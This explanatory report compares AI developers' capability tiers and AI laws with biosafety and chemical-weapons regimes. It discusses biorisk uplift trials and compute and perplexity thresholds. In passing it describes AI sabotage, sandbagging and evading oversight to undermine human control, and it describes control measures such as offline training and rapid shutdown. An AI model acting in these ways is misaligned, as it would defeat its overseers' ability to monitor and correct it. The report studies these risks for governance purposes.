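
### The original AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave each model a single AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on US biosafety levels:

- ASL-1 was for models that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
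- ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, whose help was still too unreliable to matter or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic put its own models here at the time.
- ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.
- ASL-4 and above had no definitions yet. Anthropic promised to write the tests for each level before it built models at the level below.

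In 2023, Anthropic used "ASL" for both how dangerous a model was and its safeguards, so an ASL-3 model was one that needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic separated the two in October 2024, much as biosafety separates risk groups from biosafety levels. Since then, capability thresholds have described what a model can do, and ASLs have described only the safeguards.

A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it has ordered, but a developer has to train a model and test it to find out what it can do. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to test a model each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute combines raw computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold safety margin in effective compute. If a model passed with exactly that margin, a fourfold increase before the next test would still leave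 it below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic planned in 2024 had overlapping barriers, much as a BSL-3 laboratory has both a cabinet and controlled airflow. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the user. Classifiers, smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous content, would check requests and answers in real time. Other systems would review conversations afterwards, and a response team would fix any new "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Staff would need another person's approval to access the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can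 run the model without the developer's safeguards.

### Anthropic's four current thresholds

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8. It has four thresholds, each with a plan for Anthropic and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | What reaches it | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|---|
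| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model that could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply at least ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make a similar argument that also covers well-funded groups |
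| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | AI with extensive access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy and stealth that serious sabotage is plausible | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself |

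The weapons thresholds differ mainly in who the model helps. For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19 and a pool of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The distinction between the thresholds resembles the one between known and engineered pathogens, which US dual-use policy has also struggled to draw.

The threshold for misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model with little access to anything important might fall below the threshold, but it could cross it if a company let it help train its successors. This makes the threshold closer to a biosafety level, which also depends on the procedure, than to a risk group.

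For automated research, "dramatic acceleration" means that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. AI tools would not cross the threshold if they merely kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for its existing protections but no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". Instead, it asks developers to argue that their safeguards are adequate, and it accepts that they may disagree about what makes a good argument. WHO made a similar change when it replaced numbered laboratory levels with controls chosen by risk assessment.

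### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other developers do, but it says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Under earlier versions of the policy, it promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did.

The reason it gives is that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Biosafety is different because a laboratory that adopts BSL-3 protects its staff and neighbours whatever other laboratories do, while a careful AI developer cannot protect the public from a rival's model. The argument has limits, though, because a developer's safeguards still prevent misuse of its own model, and every developer can point to its rivals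 as a reason to do less.

Anthropic has kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold:

- If it has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
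- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic publishes a risk assessment every three to six months. Its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the assessment relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Outside review is required only when an assessment covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the Trust requests it.

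### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) rates each model separately in three categories, so a model can be High in one and below High in another.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without human intervention when connected to equipment |
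| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

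Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no real precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

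The controls differ by category. For models with High cybersecurity ability, OpenAI requires protection against malicious users and, when it uses the model widely inside the company, against the model's own misbehaviour. For High self-improvement ability, it requires only stronger security.

OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangers that miss any of the five criteria can go into a separate group for further research, which includes nuclear threats and "sandbagging", when a model performs differently in tests than it would in real use. Requiring a danger to be measurable keeps the tiers workable, but it can leave out serious dangers, much as the chemical schedules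 leave out chlorine.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may weaken its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than that developer's.

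Astra was the first model to reach Critical, for its cybersecurity ability, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released it two days later, on September 3, with protections that it had "significantly strengthened" (*Safety overview*, 2026). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

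OpenAI has since described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. It trains models in environments without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

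### Google's Critical and Tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Version 3.1, published on April 17, has five Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out how a model without safeguards could foreseeably cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities the model would need to do so.

For each Critical level, Google recommends how well the model's weights should be protected against theft. It uses a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers.

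- Level 2+ (RAND's level 2 with extra measures) applies to models that could help people with limited or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Level 2+ also applies to models that could greatly assist cyberattacks or, as an exploratory category, manipulate people on a large scale.
- Level 3 applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress.
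- Level 4 applies when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

The recommended security depends on the potential harm, who might steal the model, and the drawbacks of protecting it. Google reasons that the groups who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be those most capable of stealing it. For cyberattacks, it expects defenders to adapt and judges that stronger security would slow innovation too much. The chemical schedules similarly take phosgene's industrial uses into account.

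The April version added two Tracked Capability Levels for lower but still significant risks. One covers help with weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they would seriously undermine human control.

At either kind of level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. At a Critical level it also prepares a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. The procedure resembles WHO's assessment of initial and residual risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the review of safeguards applies only to external release. For automated research and loss of human control, it also covers high-risk use inside the company.

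Google leaves it to "the appropriate governance function" within the company to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That function can consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, in which case releasing another may add little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI make comparable allowances. A biosafety officer would not normally accept weaker containment because a neighboring laboratory had poor containment, but AI models compete with each other in a way that pathogens in separate laboratories do not.

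### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose AI models, those with systemic risk and those without. A model belongs in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can place a model in the stricter tier even if its training used less computing. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

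The computing power used to train a model serves as a trigger, much like the tonnage thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A developer can calculate it, and often predict it before training starts, but it does not measure what the model can do.

The Act's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, adds finer divisions by requiring signatories to define their own tiers for each systemic risk. The main conditions, which METR quotes, are that the tiers must be measurable, be based on model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. That last condition prevents a developer from running out of tiers, as Anthropic might have done if it had built an ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4.

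California's SB 53 sets no capability tiers of its own. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law does not require this. Developers must follow the framework they publish, so a company's own tiers can become legally binding on it.

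Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, closer to California's law. Like that law, it relies on developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework has three numbered tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release.

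The two OpenAI documents define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the minimum at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Yet its Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same words as the framework's High and Critical levels. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the amount of harm it was trying to prevent, such different definitions should probably have led to different thresholds.

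### Two models under the current rules

Suppose a large developer trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The model could help someone with a science degree make a known biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm, but it could not replace a leading specialist and has no other dangerous abilities.

Anthropic would apply at least its ASL-3 protections to the model. OpenAI would rate it High and require safeguards before release. Google would place it at a Critical level if the expected harm were severe, or at a Tracked level if the harm were only significant. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. But the model would fall below California's computing threshold, so it would not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

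Suppose the developer trains a second model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and finds no dangerous abilities in it. No company threshold would apply, but the EU presumption and California's law both would. The laws therefore cover some harmless models and could miss a dangerous one that takes little computing to train. The company schemes are based on dangerous abilities, but they work only if the developer has a policy and its tests are good enough, and the quality of the tests is difficult to establish.

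### Sorting data instead of models

Another option is to control biological data before anyone trains a model on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for doing this. The levels are named after biosafety levels but have no other connection to them, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

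| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
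| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from potential human pandemic families more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. They would bring their software to the data and take away only results that had passed a check.

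There is some evidence that controlling data could work. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models that performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left out certain virus data. But the proposal assumes that dangerous abilities come mainly from the more restricted kinds of data. If models could learn the same abilities from large amounts of BDL-1 data, the levels would need revising. The controls would apply only to new data, since restricting data that is already public would achieve little.

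Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time, and scientists could appeal. Unlike US dual-use policy, the rules would cover private laboratories as well as federally funded ones. Regulators would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, which would avoid the dilemma officials faced over whether to put the COVID-19 virus on the select agent list.

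Bloomfield and colleagues criticise dual-use policy for relying on what results scientists "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase about what a model might learn. They acknowledge that the Board would have to turn these outcome-based definitions into objective rules that list the virus families, types of data and quantities at each level.

### The AI schemes beside the older regimes

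AI developers classify their own models, much as laboratories often choose their own biosafety level. But American laboratories choose from levels that CDC and NIH define, while AI developers generally define their own tiers too.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Trigger | Tiers | Controls in stricter tiers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Laboratory work | Assessment of the agent, procedure and staff | BSL-1 to BSL-4 | Stricter practices, equipment and buildings | The laboratory, with its biosafety committee |
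| US dual-use policy, 2026 | Research projects | Expected outcome and its consequences | No special review, potential DGOF, DGOF | Independent review, or no federal funding | The scientist and institution first, then the funding agency |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals and the sites that handle them | A place on a schedule, often with a quantity | Three schedules, plus unscheduled organic chemicals | Tighter limits, declarations and inspections | Member states |
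| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models and some of their uses | Capability or usage threshold | Four thresholds, not a single ladder | ASL-3 protections, monitoring and published risk assessments | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Models, by category of danger | Capability threshold | High and Critical | Safeguards before release, or already during development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
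| Google, version 3.1 | Models, by category of danger | Capability threshold | Tracked and Critical | Risk assessment, with a safety case and recommended security at Critical levels | Google's internal governance bodies |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | With or without systemic risk | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | The European Commission |
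| EU Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Mainly measurable capabilities | Defined by each signatory | Safeguards set out in the signatory's framework | The developer, under Commission supervision |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Large developers and their most computing-intensive models | Training operations and company revenue | No capability tiers | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports | The developer defines thresholds, and the state enforces the duties |
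| Biosecurity Data Levels (proposed) | New pathogen data | What a model could learn from the data | BDL-0 to BDL-4 | Stricter access and monitoring | The scientist, then a committee, under an independent board's rules |

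## Can AI models be sorted the way pathogens and chemicals are?

AI models differ widely in how much harm they could do, so it makes sense to give the more dangerous ones stricter safeguards. The CDC and NIH biosafety handbook provides a ready-made procedure for choosing a level and summarises what experts know about individual pathogens. Regulators could publish a similar summary for each AI model, so that hospitals and schools could see which uses are safe. More than 200 experts contribute to the handbook, whereas AI developers mostly write their own tiers.

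Critics of the comparison argue that the two fields are too different. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which medicine understands fairly well. An AI model could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy or politics, and nobody can list all the routes in advance. Well-funded public health systems also support biosafety, and laboratory staff follow the rules partly to avoid falling ill, an incentive that AI researchers don't have to carry out safety tests.

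Some of this criticism is out of date. A few years ago nobody had to report an AI incident, but laws in the EU, California and New York now require some developers to do so. The difference in incentives remains, and it is a reason to make AI rules binding even though American biosafety guidance is mostly advisory. The many routes to harm make it hard to cover every danger with a single scale, and OpenAI and Google already rate each kind of danger separately instead. Tiers could still work for one danger at a time, such as help with biological weapons, if developers can measure a model's ability in that area and enforce the controls.

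### A measurement that depends on the method

A pathogen's risk group depends on properties that usually change slowly. Doctors have decades of experience with Ebola, and what is known about how it spreads changes little from year to year.

A model's measured ability can change within weeks, even if the model stays the same. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, explain that a model can do more when combined with software for planning and using other tools. Further training can also restore abilities that the developer tried to leave out. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Other researchers then trained it on data from 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Two careful testers could therefore put the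 same model in different tiers.

Biosafety has a milder version of this problem, which laboratories partly address by rating the work as well as the agent. A developer could similarly test a model with the best tools and extra training that an attacker would plausibly have. However, better tools may appear after release and make every existing copy of the model more dangerous, as if a new technique made every stored sample of a virus more infectious.

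Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Tiers don't need such a scale, since risk groups rank pathogens without implying that Group 4 is twice as dangerous as Group 2. But Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the speed of AI progress assumes that someone can measure progress in consistent units.

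Lewis also complains that every available measure tracks something related to ability rather than ability itself. This complaint is more serious for tiers, because a test could rank models in the wrong order. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model answered 43.8% of one set of specialised laboratory questions correctly and virologists working within their own specialities answered 22.1%, but few people would conclude from this that the model is twice as good at virology.

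### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says it has reached a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Quick tests help rule out danger when a model fails them, but they no longer distinguish between models once every new one passes.

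Anthropic has responded by applying stricter safeguards as a precaution, much as biosafety officers do when they lack data on a new agent. It found this manageable for its ASL-3 protections. Its uncertainty has done more damage outside the company, because it is a weak argument for asking every other developer to accept the same burden.

Researchers compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the early studies and found no clear evidence that AI made a meaningful difference. They also pointed out that an attacker needs materials, skills and a laboratory as well as information.

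That review was soon out of date. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than people who had only the internet.

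AI help also had a large effect on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices, 10 of them from fields such as English and philosophy, for eight sets of biology tasks. Chan and colleagues report that those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

Someone with a good plan or a correct answer still has much to do before an experiment works. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small pilot in a real laboratory, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought.

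### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This is almost certainly the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because the Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded it.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a BSL-2 laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their own materials from an inventory. The AI group could use the leading models from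 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

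The first row shows the main result, a difference well within what chance would produce. On growing cells, the difference was statistically significant only among people with good attendance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

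The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the completion rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, they would have needed about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of telling a 5% completion rate from a 10% one.

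Even a conclusive result would not have applied directly to a real attacker. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. But some participants in the AI group barely used the AI, and 40% of the group never showed it an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of an obstacle than people assume.

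Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also came out during the trial, and participants could use Claude Opus 4.1 only from four days before the end. The results were published in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Most people may have stopped using a model by the time a two-year study of it is published, whereas a virus is usually still the same after that long.

Slow trials would be more useful if they showed that an old model helped a lot, because a newer one would probably help at least as much. An inconclusive result doesn't establish such a minimum. Developers could learn more from future trials by repeating the same tasks with each generation of models and by recording partial progress, which Hong and colleagues found more revealing than completion alone. The results would form a record similar to the disease record that biosafety officers rely on, though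 it would take years to build.

### Training compute compared with lists and tonnes

If ability is hard to measure, regulators could use a trigger that is easy to check, as the older regimes do. A list of pathogens works because samples of the same virus are usually much alike, so a laboratory can learn a good deal from the name. Regulators would learn little from a list of AI models until somebody had tested each one, and they would need to add new models every few months, whereas the 2012 list of dual-use agents went 12 years without a change.

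Training compute resembles the chemical tonnage thresholds more closely, and a regulator can check it without deciding how dangerous the model is. But the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, whereas a tonne of phosgene is as toxic now as it was in 1997, when the Convention took effect. As a made-up example, suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut that to a third each year. After one year, training a model with the same ability would take 10²⁶ operations, and California's law would no longer cover such a model. After four years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

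In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Most of Anthropic's new models would therefore fall below the threshold for frontier models in California's law, though the largest could still exceed it.

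The kind of training also matters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that training techniques differ in how much ability they add for a given amount of computing. One example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at greater length. Two models trained with the same total amount of computing could therefore differ widely in what they can do.

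Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve. That would cover more harmless models, which is tolerable if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to run tests. Compute is much less suitable as the sole basis for deciding whether to restrict a model.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick, perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers often use its logarithm, known as loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers use rewards to teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

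Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when training methods do. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

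Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

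| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback Kaplan raises, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported, is that a developer could make the number look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. The third is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

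Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens (pieces of text) than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes the models look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might have its own reasons to dislike the yardstick, but outside evidence supports Kaplan's first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ability grew about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If that also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

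Kaplan describes loss as a rough lower bound on ability. A very low loss would therefore be a good reason to put a model in a strict tier, but a model with a higher loss might still belong there. He would also measure the finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers, but developers would again have to rely on tests with uncertain results.

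### Models with many ordinary uses

Biosafety levels don't depend on how useful a pathogen is, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules take a chemical's legitimate uses into account. The Convention's approach seems to suit AI better, because a model that might help a poisoner also helps millions of students and office workers. Phosgene is in Schedule 3 partly because industry uses it widely. By the same reasoning, a popular model would belong in a lower tier, with declarations and occasional inspections.

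If AI models could be placed in a lower tier for being useful, as chemicals can be, the most capable models might move down just as they became more dangerous. New industrial uses for phosgene do not make it more poisonous, but the abilities that make a general-purpose model useful are often the ones that make it dangerous. An upgrade that helps vaccine researchers may also help an attacker. It would be safer to set the tier by danger and consider usefulness when choosing the controls, for example by leaving ordinary questions unrestricted and asking for proof of identity before giving detailed help with virology.

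Specialised biological models fit the schedules better because they have fewer users and narrower purposes. Their availability does not currently seem to depend on how dangerous they are. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. It found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, and that a tool's potential for misuse did not correlate with how easily people could get it.

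The Convention's general purpose criterion has a different advantage because it covers dangers nobody has listed. Researchers once used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. A list of dangerous models would probably have left it out, but a rule about purpose would have allowed its use for medicine and prohibited its use for weapons.

Such a rule would be harder to enforce for models than for chemicals. An implausibly large stock of a chemical is evidence of harmful intent, but an attacker and a student each need only one copy of a model, or one account, so quantity can't be used to tell them apart.

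A company that runs a model on its own computers can get other evidence by monitoring requests and checking who is making them. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that users should need a biosafety certificate, or a similar assurance, to access models with sufficiently dangerous biological abilities. This borrows biosafety's idea that the right controls depend partly on staff competence. It would also address accidents by well-meaning amateurs, which a rule about purpose would miss.

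Neither check works once anyone can download the model. For AI, the criterion is probably most useful as a backstop for models outside the tiers. Making a biological or chemical weapon is already illegal whatever tools someone uses, so the useful addition would be to require developers to take reasonable precautions with those models, much as governments must with chlorine.

### Containing something that people can copy

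If a laboratory learns that a pathogen is in too low a tier, it can move the samples to a more secure room or destroy them. Similarly, a developer can add safeguards to a model or withdraw it while the model stays on the developer's own computers. Once the developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, moving the model to a stricter tier does not restrict the copies.

Neither an escaped pathogen nor a published model can be recalled, and a pathogen also spreads without anyone's help. But outbreaks can end, and people can gain immunity. A copied model keeps working as long as someone has a computer to run it, although it may matter less as defences improve. The timing of classification is therefore more important for AI. Officials could start with strict rules for SARS-CoV-2 and relax them later. If a developer classifies a model's risk too low and publishes the weights,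 it can't undo the mistake, so a developer that wants to start strict has to withhold the weights until testing is done.

The highest tiers for AI models also require security that may not exist yet. Laboratories have operated at BSL-4 for decades, but according to a RAND report cited by Anthropic, it is "currently not possible" to protect model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic thinks the strongest safeguards in its earlier policy might have been impossible without collective action.

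A strict tier at one company also does not restrict a similar model at another. US dual-use policy has a comparable gap for privately funded research. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to solving the problem, because its members accept the same rules, restrict trade with non-members and can demand inspections of each other.

An AI treaty could copy this by inspecting large computing centres instead of chemical plants, but that depends on dangerous models needing a lot of computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Kaplan's disclosure is bad news for such plans, since computing clusters too small to be monitored might soon be enough for such models. Chemical inspectors have a similar problem, because they can watch large factories but might never find a small secret workshop. The Convention is still worth having, partly because it makes a large arsenal hard to build,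 but a single copy of a dangerous model may be enough to cause trouble.

A tier that binds only one developer can still help if that developer's models are the most capable, because its safeguards give others time to prepare before rivals catch up. The benefit shrinks as rivals get closer.

### One model under three tests

Suppose a developer has trained a general assistant with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. In a trial, novices with the model completed practice laboratory tasks 1.5 times as often as novices without it, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.8. The developer wants to offer the model to everyone and let it operate other software. Tens of millions of people would use it for ordinary work. The model and the three tests below are invented, but each test follows the logic of an older regime.

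**A biosafety-style test** starts with the hazard and adjusts for the use and the users. Help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, though the trial did not establish how large the hazard is. Access to other software makes the model more capable, and the users have no training or supervision. The test errs on the side of caution when there is doubt, so the model goes in Level 3 of 4, which requires strong security and real-time checks on users' requests.

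**A DURC-style test**, modelled on the 2026 policy, depends on what outcome experts would expect from the project. They don't see a substantial risk of catastrophe, so there is no ban. But the trial can't rule out a large effect, and they judge the likelihood "non-trivial", so an independent body must review the release before it goes ahead.

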